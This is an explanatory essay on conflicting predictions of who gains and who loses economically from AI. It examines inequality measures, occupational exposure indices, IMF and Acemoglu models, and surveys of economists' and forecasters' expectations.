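# How to Resolve Disputed Predictions of Who Gains and Who Loses from AI

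## What does it mean to predict who will gain and who will lose from AI?

A distributional prediction is a claim about how a change will divide gains and losses among groups of people, firms or countries. Governments, international bodies, research institutes and companies have published many such claims about artificial intelligence (AI). They usually appear in impact assessments, which are reports that estimate the effects of a technology or policy, mostly before they occur, to inform a decision. The claims often contradict each other, and two short articles from 2026 illustrate how.

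*No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (Atkinson 2026), published in April by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, disputes arguments that AI will sharply widen the income gap in the United States. Robert Atkinson doesn't expect three or four AI companies to capture most of the economy's growth. He argues that carmakers, hotels and insurers will still exist and will buy AI as a tool, and that competition among AI suppliers will limit the suppliers' profits. He also disputes that AI will do every job, and lists occupations he thinks machines will not take over, including undertakers, plumbers and nurses. Where automation does remove jobs, he adds, it also lowers prices, and people spend what they save on things that create work elsewhere.

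The remaining argument is that AI makes well-paid knowledge workers more productive and leaves manual and service workers behind. He finds this more plausible, but thinks AI would have the opposite effect. If it eliminated half the jobs of lawyers, consultants and psychiatrists, there would be fewer high earners, and everybody else would pay less for their services. He also argues that American inequality owes much more to the hedge fund manager earning $500 million than to the doctor earning half a million, and that AI will not change that. Atkinson (2026) states the assumption behind this reasoning in *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, where he sees no reason to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all mental work, any time soon.

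In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (November 2026), Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian government and former economics professor, writes that AI seems to help weaker workers most. He cites a study of customer-support agents in which novices gained more than veterans, and an experiment by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, who gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem and found that access to AI closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated people. If pay follows productivity, wage gaps could narrow. But when AI takes over a task, part of the income from that task moves from workers to the owners of capital. Leigh draws on a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, households that already own a lot collect most of the increase, and the gains compound. He also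 worries that, while businesses used to mostly buy their own machines, many now rent AI from a few outside companies, which could end up charging something like a toll on the whole economy.

Leigh and Atkinson contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both allow that gaps among workers may narrow, though Leigh expects junior workers to catch up and Atkinson imagines senior workers losing their jobs. Atkinson denies that inequality will "skyrocket" but doesn't say how large a rise would count, and Leigh says only that total inequality could go up. Both could therefore claim to have been right if inequality rose moderately.

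### The parts of a prediction

To understand exactly what a prediction of who will gain and who will lose from AI means, a reader needs to know which groups the author compares, by what measure, over what period, against what counterfactual, and under what policies. Authors often leave some of these out, which hides a surprising amount of disagreement.

The choice of groups can reverse a result. In *AI's impact on income inequality in the US*, the commentary that Atkinson attacks for having things backwards, Sam Manning (2024) accepts that the least skilled workers within a single occupation have gained the most from AI. He expects the opposite across the whole economy, because the people best placed to use AI work at computers, and people who work at computers tend to earn more. He estimates that the potential boost to productivity peaks in jobs that pay around $90,000 a year. So AI may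 help new programmers more than experienced ones, but also help programmers more than cleaners. Owners of capital also differ enormously among themselves. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) calls a model with just two classes, workers and capitalists, much too simplistic. He thinks the differences among owners make a shift of income towards capital more harmful, because it adds to the dominance of a small and extremely wealthy group.

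The time horizon of a prediction matters because the same people can gain early and lose later. In Manning's account, AI first helps novice customer support workers answer more queries. As the systems improve, they answer most queries themselves, and the human job shrinks to supervising the occasional hard case, a job novices are unlikely to get. A three-year forecast that novices will gain and a twenty-year forecast that they will lose could therefore both come true.

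The counterfactual is what would have happened without the change, and nobody ever observes it. In the debate over whether globalisation had helped the poor, the economist Martin Ravallion (2004) wrote in *Competing Concepts of Inequality in the Globalization Debate* that economic integration was so pervasive that it was hard to say what the world would have looked like without it. AI presents a similar problem. Krugman argues that workers' share of American income was already falling before the AI boom. If so, a further fall is not by itself evidence that AI had an effect.

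In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes one scenario in which AI widens inequality and another in which AI narrows it, without choosing between them. He thinks the outcome depends partly on education, training and competition among AI firms, and that tax policy could help spread the gains. A forecast that assumes current policy and one that assumes a new tax on capital are therefore forecasts of different things.

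### One outcome, four headlines

The choice of measure is easiest to see with numbers. Five ideas recur throughout this subject:

- The **pay ratio** is the average pay of a higher-paid group divided by that of a lower-paid group.
- The **labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers, as opposed to owners of capital.
- The **top-10% wealth share** is the fraction of all household wealth that the wealthiest tenth of households own. Wealth is a stock of assets and income is a flow, so this share can move when share prices move, even if nobody's pay does.
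- The **Gini coefficient** condenses a whole distribution into one number, from 0 (everyone has the same) to nearly 1 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between every pair of people, divided by twice the mean. In symbols, G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ), for n people with incomes x and mean income μ.
- An **absolute gain** is a rise in a group's own income. A **relative gain** is an improvement in its position against other groups, such as a larger share of the total.

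Suppose an economy has a total income of 100. Lower-paid workers earn 20, higher-paid workers earn 40, and owners of capital receive the remaining 40. After AI spreads, total income is 120. Lower-paid workers earn 22, higher-paid workers still earn 40, and owners receive 58. For simplicity, the three groups are the same size and don't overlap.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid workers' income | 20 | 22 |
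| Higher-paid workers' income | 40 | 40 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 58 |
| Pay ratio | 2.0 | 1.82 |
| Labour share | 60% | 51.7% |
| Lower-paid workers' share of all income | 20% | 18.3% |
| Gini coefficient, pay only | 0.167 | 0.145 |
| Gini coefficient, all income | 0.133 | 0.200 |

This table supports four true claims. AI narrows the pay gap, since the pay ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.82. AI shifts income from workers to owners, since the labour share drops by more than eight percentage points. AI reduces the share of income going to the lowest paid, from 20% to 18.3%. And AI makes the lowest paid 10% better off. A reader who saw only the first and third claims would probably think one of them was wrong. The Gini coefficient falls if it covers only workers, because the lower-paid close in slightly on the higher-paid, but rises if it includes owners, who pull away from both.

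The example is artificial, but *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund, reports a similar pattern, which an optimist and a pessimist could both cite accurately. It uses a single model of the United Kingdom in which AI spreads between 2014 and 2048. In the baseline, the Gini coefficient for wages falls by 1.73 points on a scale of 100, because AI takes over tasks mainly from high earners. The Gini coefficient for wealth rises by 7.18 points, because those same high earners own most of the assets whose returns go up. The model assumes rather than predicts that capital's share of income rises by 5.5 points, a shift of the same size as in the earlier wave of automation.

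The other parts of a prediction can change who counts as gaining or losing from AI, even if the table stays the same. Suppose the economy would have grown to 110 without AI, with each group keeping its old share: 22 for the lower-paid, 44 for the higher-paid and 44 for the owners. Then AI left the higher-paid with 4 less and the owners with 14 more. The lower-paid are still 10% better off than before, but they would have been without AI too.

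Or suppose the government takes a third of the owners' extra 18 and gives it to the lower-paid. The lower-paid end up with 28, or 23.3% of the total, so their share has grown. This assumes the tax doesn't change output, which is itself a contested prediction. When Rockall and colleagues let firms in their model choose how much AI to adopt, a 15% tax on capital lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points but also cuts output by 26.9%. That large drop depends on how strongly the firms in the model react to the tax.

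### Which disagreements are real?

Some disputes are only apparent, because each side answers a different question. Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, examined one such dispute. Many economists said that global inequality had been falling since about 1990, while campaigners said that it was exploding, though both drew on mostly the same data. Between 1988 and 2008, the ordinary Gini coefficient for the world, which depends on the ratios between incomes, fell from 0.72 to 0.71, while the absolute version, which depends on the gaps in money, rose from 0.72 to 0.90 (Ravallion scaled the two to start level). Over those twenty years, the poorest 5% of people gained about 7 cents a day each and the richest 1% gained almost $70.

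Asking both parties to forecast the same number can show whether their dispute is only apparent. If Atkinson and Leigh each wrote down the pay ratio they expect, their answers might be close. They would be much less likely to agree on the labour share, and that dispute would be about facts.

Part of that dispute concerns competition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that prices for large language models have fallen and that the technical lead has changed hands repeatedly, which supports Atkinson's argument. It also finds that a few firms control much of the computing power, data and skill that AI requires, and it expects the risks to competition to intensify, which is closer to Leigh's fear. The present evidence therefore favours Atkinson, but whether competition will last is uncertain. Even if it does, his argument doesn't address Leigh's point that ordinary shareholders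 would gain. Rockall and colleagues assume perfectly competitive producers, so no AI firm earns monopoly profits, yet wealth inequality in their model still widens because returns rise for owners of capital in general.

Atkinson and Manning also differ on a factual question, whether AI will displace high earners or complement them. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and researchers' indices tend to put well-paid office work near the top. But exposure alone does not show whether those workers will gain or lose. AI can displace workers by doing work they were paid for, which lowers demand for their labour, or complement them by making their remaining tasks more valuable, which raises demand. Barr points out that workers whom AI does not affect are lucky if it mostly substitutes for labour, but are left behind if it mostly augments labour. Manning expects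 AI to complement high earners in the near term and so predicts a wider pay gap. Atkinson's thought experiment about lawyers assumes that AI displaces them, which narrows the gap. That result also depends on the displaced lawyers finding decent work and on their former clients, rather than the software's owners, keeping the savings.

Rockall and colleagues ran their model with and without complementarity. With displacement alone, the wage Gini falls by 1.73 points. When they add complementarity, it falls by only 0.22 points, while the increase in the wealth Gini barely changes, at 7.16 points. If their model is roughly right, the argument between Atkinson and Manning matters a good deal for predicting wage inequality but hardly at all for predicting wealth inequality.

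Leigh's optimism about pay also depends on the factual assumption that higher productivity leads to higher wages, and he has acknowledged elsewhere that it doesn't always. His March 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), cites work by the economist Daron Acemoglu on what happens when displaced workers compete with other people for new jobs. Lower-skilled workers can lose out even if AI has made them more productive.

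Even if the parties settled all of this and agreed on every entry in the table, they could still disagree about who had lost. The higher-paid workers earned 40 before AI and earn 40 after it, so they lost nothing compared with their own past income. But their share of the total fell from 40% to a third, and they earn 4 less than they would have if the economy had grown without AI. Which of these counts as a loss depends on what people are entitled to expect from growth, which is a moral question.

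A group's average raises a harder question, because it can hide individual losses. Suppose the lower-paid group has 20 members who each earned 1 before AI, and that afterwards 16 of them earn 1.375 and four have no job. The group's income is 22, as in the table. Among people still in work, the pay ratio looks even better, at about 1.45, because the four who lost their jobs are no longer counted. Guy Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, makes the general point that equalising gains among the remaining workers are irrelevant to those who no longer have the job. Counting the people who lost their jobs does not settle how heavily their losses should weigh against the gains of the other 16.

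Anyone who uses a standard measure of inequality accepts an answer to that question, whether or not they notice. The Gini coefficient does not change when two people swap places in the income distribution, as Ravallion observed in 2004. His example was China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which he and Shaohua Chen estimated would leave the country's Gini almost unchanged, although rural families tended to lose and urban families to gain. Other measures require the user to make the moral choice explicitly. An index devised by the British economist Anthony Atkinson (not the Atkinson of ITIF) includes a number for how strongly its user objects to inequality. Ravallion calculated that global inequality fell between 1988 and 2008 for any setting up to 4 and rose at a setting of 5. Researchers rarely go above 2, so most would report a fall, but the income data give no reason to rule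 out the higher setting.

Ordinary people split over these choices too. Ravallion asked 460 of his students whether incomes of 2, 4 and 6 are more unequal than incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and 56% said they were. The gaps are wider in the richer set, but the ratios are the same because every income has doubled. Economists have mostly judged inequality by the ratios. The choice matters because growth in developing countries has tended to reduce poverty while widening the absolute gaps between incomes. Someone who counts a wider gap as a loss to the poor will judge the same decade of growth differently from someone who looks only at whether the poor can buy more than before, even if both have perfect data on everyone's income.

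## How do policy reports work out their predictions?

Most predictions about who will gain from AI begin with lists of tasks. Researchers rate each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up, then combine the ratings into an exposure score for each occupation. Next they decide whether AI will displace the exposed workers or complement them. They put that decision into an economic model to predict wages and sometimes employment. The more thorough studies also add income from capital.

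Policy reports draw some of their inputs from surveys of what people do at work, what they earn and what they own. Nearly all their inputs about AI itself are judgements or assumptions, so two competent teams can start from the same labour statistics and reach opposite conclusions.

### Rating tasks and occupations

The lists of tasks mostly come from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 900 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. Researchers differ in how they judge what AI can do with these tasks.

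Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2017 index started much of this literature, judged whole occupations instead of tasks. According to Steele and Cruz (2026) in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a machine-learning model on nine O\*NET variables for things they expected to be hard to automate, such as dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability that machines could do the entire job. The broad job losses that many readers inferred from these probabilities did not occur in the years that followed. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) asked online workers to score work activities against a 23-point rubric of suitability for machine learning.

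Michael Webb (2020) extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and counted how often similar pairs appear in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Edward Felten and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 people online whether each of ten AI applications, including translation and image recognition, could help with each of 52 human abilities. They then weighted each ability by its importance in each job.

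Most current work relies on exposure scores that a team led by Tyna Eloundou at OpenAI first released in 2023. The team asked both people and GPT-4 whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality. They estimated that 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half exposed.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) extended this method beyond the United States by having ChatGPT score the tasks in an international classification of occupations. That classification doesn't record how important each task is, so the ILO's researchers weighted all tasks equally in the 2023 edition of their report. In the 2025 edition, they estimated that about one in four of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure.

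The newest indices are based on what people ask AI to do. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026) counted a task as exposed only if it appeared often enough in conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and Eloundou's team had rated it feasible. The average occupation scores 0.08 on their index, compared with 0.32 on Eloundou's team's estimate of the share of a job that a language model could fully automate. Steele and Cruz built an index from Claude and ChatGPT usage. About 85% of tasks drew no Claude queries in their sample, which covered a week in August 2025. They gave those tasks an exposure of 5% and the most queried tasks 80%. Usage data can rank tasks, but Steele and Cruz assumed the 5% and 80% figures.

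### How far the indices disagree

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared the indices with American wages. A correlation of +1 would mean that exposure rises in lockstep with pay, and −1 that it falls in lockstep. The occupations in the right-hand column are the ones that Steele and Cruz found at the top of each list.

| Index | Basis | Correlation with wages | Most exposed occupation |
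|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2017) | Labels for whole jobs | −0.56 | Telemarketer |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | Ratings of work activities | −0.07 | Mechanical drafter |
| Webb (2020) | AI patents | +0.27 | Wastewater treatment operator |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | Ratings of human abilities | +0.54 | Genetic counsellor |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2024) | Ratings of tasks by people and GPT-4 | +0.42 | Telephone operator |

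The ILO's 2023 index also correlates positively with wages, at +0.28. The choice of index therefore partly determines whether a report finds that AI will mainly reach the well paid or the badly paid. The change of sign reflects a change in the technology. Frey and Osborne treated creativity and social skill as barriers to automation, and generative AI has since overcome some of those barriers. The positive correlation is therefore the better guide to present-day AI.

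Even indices that agree about wages can disagree about jobs. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's index and Felten's, and finds that the newest indices are only weakly related to those that came before language models. Indices that match closely may share data. Steele and Cruz's index has a correlation of 0.89 with Massenkoff and McCrory's, but both use Claude conversations from 2025.

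Two papers criticize the use of language models to rate exposure to AI. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, cite a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the Eloundou rubric to three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that more than 20% of task labels changed when they varied only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When they gave the models news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, less than 1.6% of the labels changed.

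Mouchel and colleagues also note that theoretical exposure is far higher than observed use of Claude, and they treat scores closer to observed use as more realistic. Their reasoning is only partly convincing, since people may not have started using AI for tasks it can already do.

Schaal's results look more reassuring about how models rank occupations. He wrote a completely different prompt, averaged the answers of three models, and still got a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores. But a correlation doesn't test whether two indices agree on the level of exposure, which is where the 3.6-fold gap lies. Model-rated scores therefore seem to be decent evidence that market researchers are more exposed than roofers, but poor evidence of how much of the economy AI will affect. Some reports need only the ranking, but any error in the level carries over in full to the conclusions of reports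 that multiply by it.

Better ratings wouldn't remove the scores' other limits. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the scores treat today's way of organising work as fixed and leave out wages, the cost of installing AI and the likelihood that anyone will adopt it. Researchers also disagree about whether a high score means that a job will vanish or change.

### Displacement or complementarity?

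The IMF's *Gen-AI* (2024), a staff note on AI and the future of work, splits exposed occupations into those AI is expected to help and those it is expected to displace. It uses an index by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who used O\*NET data on the setting of each job. They counted a job as complementary to AI if mistakes would be serious and people would be unlikely to leave a machine unsupervised, as with flying an aeroplane. This is a reasonable guess about what societies will permit, but it isn't evidence that AI has raised anybody's pay. If passengers came to trust pilotless planes, pilots would move from the first group to the second without any change in their tasks.

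On this basis, the IMF estimates that 60% of workers in advanced economies are in highly exposed occupations: 27% in jobs that AI is likely to complement and 33% in jobs at greater risk of displacement. The jobs at risk are spread fairly evenly across income levels, while the jobs AI is likely to complement are concentrated at high incomes. The IMF concludes that the gains will probably go disproportionately to higher earners.

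The size of the exposed group depends on the cutoff the researchers choose. In the IMF's count of occupations, almost 70% of British employment is highly exposed. For the economic model later in the same note, the modellers counted only the most exposed 30% of hours worked, so they could compare AI with earlier automation.

Even a correct split between helped and harmed jobs would leave out which tasks a machine takes over, and that affects pay. Steele and Cruz describe work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that when a machine takes over a job's expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls. When it takes over the routine tasks, fewer people qualify for what remains and pay rises. The job's exposure score can be the same in both cases.

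Many commentaries stop at this stage and reason informally from there. Manning, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), predicts a wider pay gap and adds that automation could later move income from labour to capital. He does not estimate the size of either effect, which would require a model.

### From tasks to wages

The IMF note takes its figures on inequality from an early version of the British model that Rockall and colleagues published in full in 2025. The model treats each slice of the income distribution as a separate sector, and sets the wage in a sector by this formula:

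wage = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

Here α is the share of the sector's tasks that machines do, η is the sector's weight in the economy, Y is total output and l is the number of workers. AI can change the first three. Displacement raises α, which lowers the sector's wage. Complementarity raises η, which raises the sector's wage. Higher productivity raises Y, which raises every wage.

An example with two sectors of equal weight shows how the predicted effect on the pay gap can reverse. One sector is well paid and exposed to AI, and the other is badly paid and not exposed. The numbers are invented, except for the 10.6% growth in total output, which comes from the main scenario of Rockall and colleagues. AI raises the machines' share of tasks in the well-paid sector from 30% to 40%. Wages there fall by about 5%, wages in the other sector rise by 10.6%, and the pay gap narrows. If AI does the same tasks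 but also complements the well-paid workers, their sector's weight might rise by a tenth. The other sector's weight then falls by a tenth, because the weights must sum to one. Well-paid workers now gain about 4%, badly paid workers lose about half a percent, and the gap widens.

The published results follow this logic. All the changes below are in percentage points of the Gini coefficient, except for output.

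| Scenario in the British model | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% |
| AI, displacement only | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% |
| AI, with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% |
| AI, displacement only, firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% |

The first two rows are the most instructive to compare. Rockall and colleagues gave automation and AI the same economic mechanism and the same overall size, and changed mainly which workers were exposed. Routine work, which earlier machines took over, employed nearly half of the workers at the bottom of the income distribution and fewer than a fifth of those at the top. For AI they used Felten's index, which puts about 15% of workers near the bottom in exposed jobs and 60% of those near the top. This difference in exposure was enough to turn a predicted rise in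 wage inequality into a predicted fall. Felten's index also has the strongest link to high pay, so a different index might well have given a smaller fall.

Complementarity then pushes wage inequality back up, by an amount that depends on how strong it is assumed to be. In the 2024 note, where the IMF assumed that AI strongly supports demand for complementary occupations, wage inequality rose. The total income of low earners fell by 2%, while that of the highest earners grew by almost 8%. In the 2025 paper, complementarity removed almost all of the fall in wage inequality but did not reverse it. The same basic model of the same country has therefore produced both a rise and a very small fall in wage inequality, and neither publication has direct evidence on how strong complementarity will be.

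The IMF also ran a more optimistic scenario, in which AI raises productivity across the economy as well. Everyone gains in this scenario, from 2% for low earners to almost 14% for high earners, but wage inequality still rises.

In Rockall and colleagues' model, nobody becomes unemployed or changes occupation. Workers whose tasks disappear keep their jobs at lower pay, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out the people who usually lose most from automation. *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality*, a report by the Irish research institute ESRI, does allow for job losses. Its co-author Karina Doorley expects the Gini coefficient for income to rise "in any AI adoption scenario", because some people lose their jobs while others collect higher wages and more capital income. But the model also leaves out new occupations, and Rockall and colleagues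 acknowledge that it may therefore understate the benefits for workers.

### Adding capital

Wealth inequality rises in every row of the table, including those where wage inequality falls. When machines take over more tasks, firms want more capital. In the model, the supply of capital can't expand enough to meet that demand, even in the long run, so the return on capital rises. High earners own most of the capital. A well-paid lawyer can therefore lose wages to AI and still be better off, because her shares and pension fund gain more than she loses in salary. In the displacement scenario, output grows by 10.6% but average wages grow by only 0.2%.

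The last row is more extreme because Rockall and colleagues let firms in that scenario decide how much AI to buy. Firms save more by replacing a highly paid worker than a low-paid one, and AI is good at highly paid workers' tasks, so firms buy a lot of it. Capital's share of income then rises by 10.2 percentage points, instead of the 5.5 points assumed in the other scenarios.

The scenarios all agree about wealth partly because they share assumptions, so their agreement is only limited evidence for the prediction. In all but the last, the shift towards capital is an input rather than a result. If savers and foreign investors supplied enough new capital to bring returns back down, much of the effect would disappear. The model also assumes that policy stays the same. Still, a quite different kind of study gives the prediction some support.

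### Acemoglu's calculation

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates how much AI would add to the American economy over ten years. It uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by their average cost saving.

Acemoglu took the exposed share of the economy, 19.9%, from the Eloundou scores. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those exposed tasks within the decade, a figure from research on computer vision, which leaves about 4.6% of all tasks. For the saving, he averaged two experiments with early generative AI and got 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving comes to 14.4%. Then:

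0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) therefore rises by about 0.66% in ten years. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because many real tasks are harder to learn than the ones in the experiments. With some extra investment, GDP rises by about 1%. According to MIT's business school, the consultancy McKinsey estimates that AI could add $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. In the IMF's optimistic scenario, total factor productivity rises by almost 4%, mostly within ten years, which is about six times Acemoglu's initial 0.66%.

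His method is useful because anyone can see what drives its result. If firms could profitably automate half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the productivity gain would be 1.4%. The 23% is probably the weakest input, since it is based on the costs of cameras and image recognition, which differ from those of a chatbot that a firm can rent by the month. The exposure figure and the savings both come from the AI of 2022 and 2023, and the formula has no term for AI getting better. It also multiplies by the level of exposure, and newer models differ on that level by a factor of 3.6.

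Recent data suggest that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) use data on AI usage from January 2025 to February 2026 to estimate that the time AI already saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. Saved time may not become extra output, because people may spend it on tasks of little value or go home earlier. But if even a third of it did, the world's gain would already exceed the one Acemoglu expected for the United States after a decade.

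Acemoglu finds that AI affects demographic groups more evenly than earlier automation did and so is unlikely to increase inequality as much. He sees no evidence that it will reduce inequality in labour income, contrary to the displacement scenario of Rockall and colleagues. In his theory, low-skilled workers can lose out even as AI makes them more productive, if it gives them no new tasks. For example, if every junior translator could produce twice as much but clients wanted only slightly more translation, the price of the work could fall far enough to cut the translators' pay. He expects AI to widen the gap between capital income and labour income, as the IMF's model also predicts, even though he treats AI as a much smaller change than that model does.

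### Will poorer countries catch up?

Reports on countries follow the same steps but start with one more doubtful assumption. Few poor countries have anything like O\*NET, so researchers usually assume that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. But an IT developer in India may do rather different work from one in the United States. Lund and colleagues add that O\*NET has no separate category for people who label data to train AI, work that companies often send to poorer countries.

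The IMF estimates that highly exposed occupations employ 60% of workers in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. The ILO's 2023 estimates also fall with income, with 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries having a high potential for substitution, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Low-income countries may therefore lose a smaller share of jobs to AI, but they also have fewer jobs that AI could complement, and the IMF finds them less prepared to use it, with weaker digital infrastructure and fewer people with digital skills.

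Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put exposure, preparedness and access to data and technology into an IMF model of the world economy. They predict that AI will widen income gaps between countries and could boost growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. In their model, better preparedness and access narrow this difference but don't close it. The United Nations Development Programme, in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), likewise warns that without strong policy action AI could reverse the long narrowing of development gaps. The World Bank, in its *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, is more hopeful about "small AI", cheap applications that run on ordinary devices.

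Whether poorer countries fall behind depends heavily on how AI spreads, which exposure scores don't measure. According to the IMF note, AI could replace call centres in emerging economies and bring that business back to rich countries, and capital could follow, or AI could spread as quickly as mobile phones did and make up for shortages of teachers and doctors. At present, the evidence on use supports the more pessimistic view. Fan and Nguyen find that AI use in developing economies is largely confined to a small group of professionals, and that it spreads less easily where English isn't an official language. Both obstacles could weaken as AI gets better at other languages and cheaper to run.

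### Scenarios, dates and probabilities

Very few of these predictions come with a probability. The IMF note sets out three scenarios but gives no estimate of which is most likely. Rockall and colleagues date their predictions from 2014 to 2048 to match the length of the period they had studied for automation, so 2048 is not a forecast of when anything will happen. Manning writes of the "near-term" and the "slightly longer term". The ILO's index has no date because it measures what AI could do with existing jobs. Acemoglu comes closest to a forecast that could be proved wrong, with a ceiling on the productivity gain over ten years, but checking it would require knowing how productivity would have grown without AI.

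Frey and Osborne published a probability for each of 702 occupations, ranging from 0.3% to 99%. Each is the probability that machines will be capable of doing the job within an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They gave telemarketing 99%, but employers could still keep any number of telemarketers if people were cheaper than machines or customers preferred them.

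## Why do experts who see the same facts predict different outcomes?

Experts can agree about today's wages, exposure scores and AI models and still predict different futures. They may disagree about how fast AI will advance, or expect similar progress but disagree about how it will affect the economy. Tests of new AI models can settle disagreements about what AI can do, but they provide much less evidence about who will own it or how many new jobs will appear.

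### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, from Acemoglu, to 30, from the research group Epoch AI. He concluded that the forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how fast firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace human work.

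One of the 14 is a 2024 model by the economists Korinek and Suh, which shows how much a prediction can depend on what AI will be able to do. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and assume that machines take over harder ones as AI improves. In their model, as long as machines cannot do some tasks, human labour is scarce and keeps its value. If machines can do every task within 20 years, output grows by about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%, although everyone still has a job.

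But published forecasts are a poor test of Cunningham's explanation, because they differ in several ways at once. As *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out, forecasters with high estimates assume that AI will match people and then improve itself, while those with low estimates assume slow adoption and limited demand. The first assumption is about AI and the second is about the economy, and nobody can tell from the totals which one accounts for the gap. Some forecasters also disagree without imagining different AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

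A model's output sometimes differs from its author's own forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, has said he doesn't expect 30% annual growth in the United States over the next ten years. The list of forecasts also has a large gap on the question of who gains, because eight of the 14 do not discuss the labour share.

### What the experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two explanations by asking people what would happen under fixed assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average. Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030:

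- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and customer service agents.

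The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely firms would use it. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher probability, 45%.

Respondents then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, overall and within each scenario. The table gives the economists' median forecasts for three outcomes that are relevant to who gains.

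| | Latest figure | 2030 | 2030, if rapid | 2050 | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-10% wealth share | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

The economists therefore expect the typical household to gain in absolute terms while the wealthiest tenth pull further ahead, with rapid progress strengthening both trends. Their growth forecasts imply that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast, but their forecast for median household income is only 7% higher. The comparison is rough because it uses median answers to separate questions, but it suggests that most of the extra income would go to households above the middle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects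 of AI*, a summary of the same study, notes that the wealthiest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939.

Superforecasters expect much less change in the wealth share. Their median for 2050 is 74.5% overall and 75% with rapid AI progress, so they think rapid progress would barely affect it. AI experts agree with the economists about wealth but are more pessimistic about workers. With rapid progress, they expect the labour share to drop to 40% by 2050 and median household income to reach only $95,000.

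Still, Karger and colleagues found that people within each group differed more than the groups differed from one another. Profession seems to explain less of this disagreement than it did of the argument over the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yielding crops in poor countries), in which authors' conclusions correlated with their backgrounds.

### Splitting up the spread

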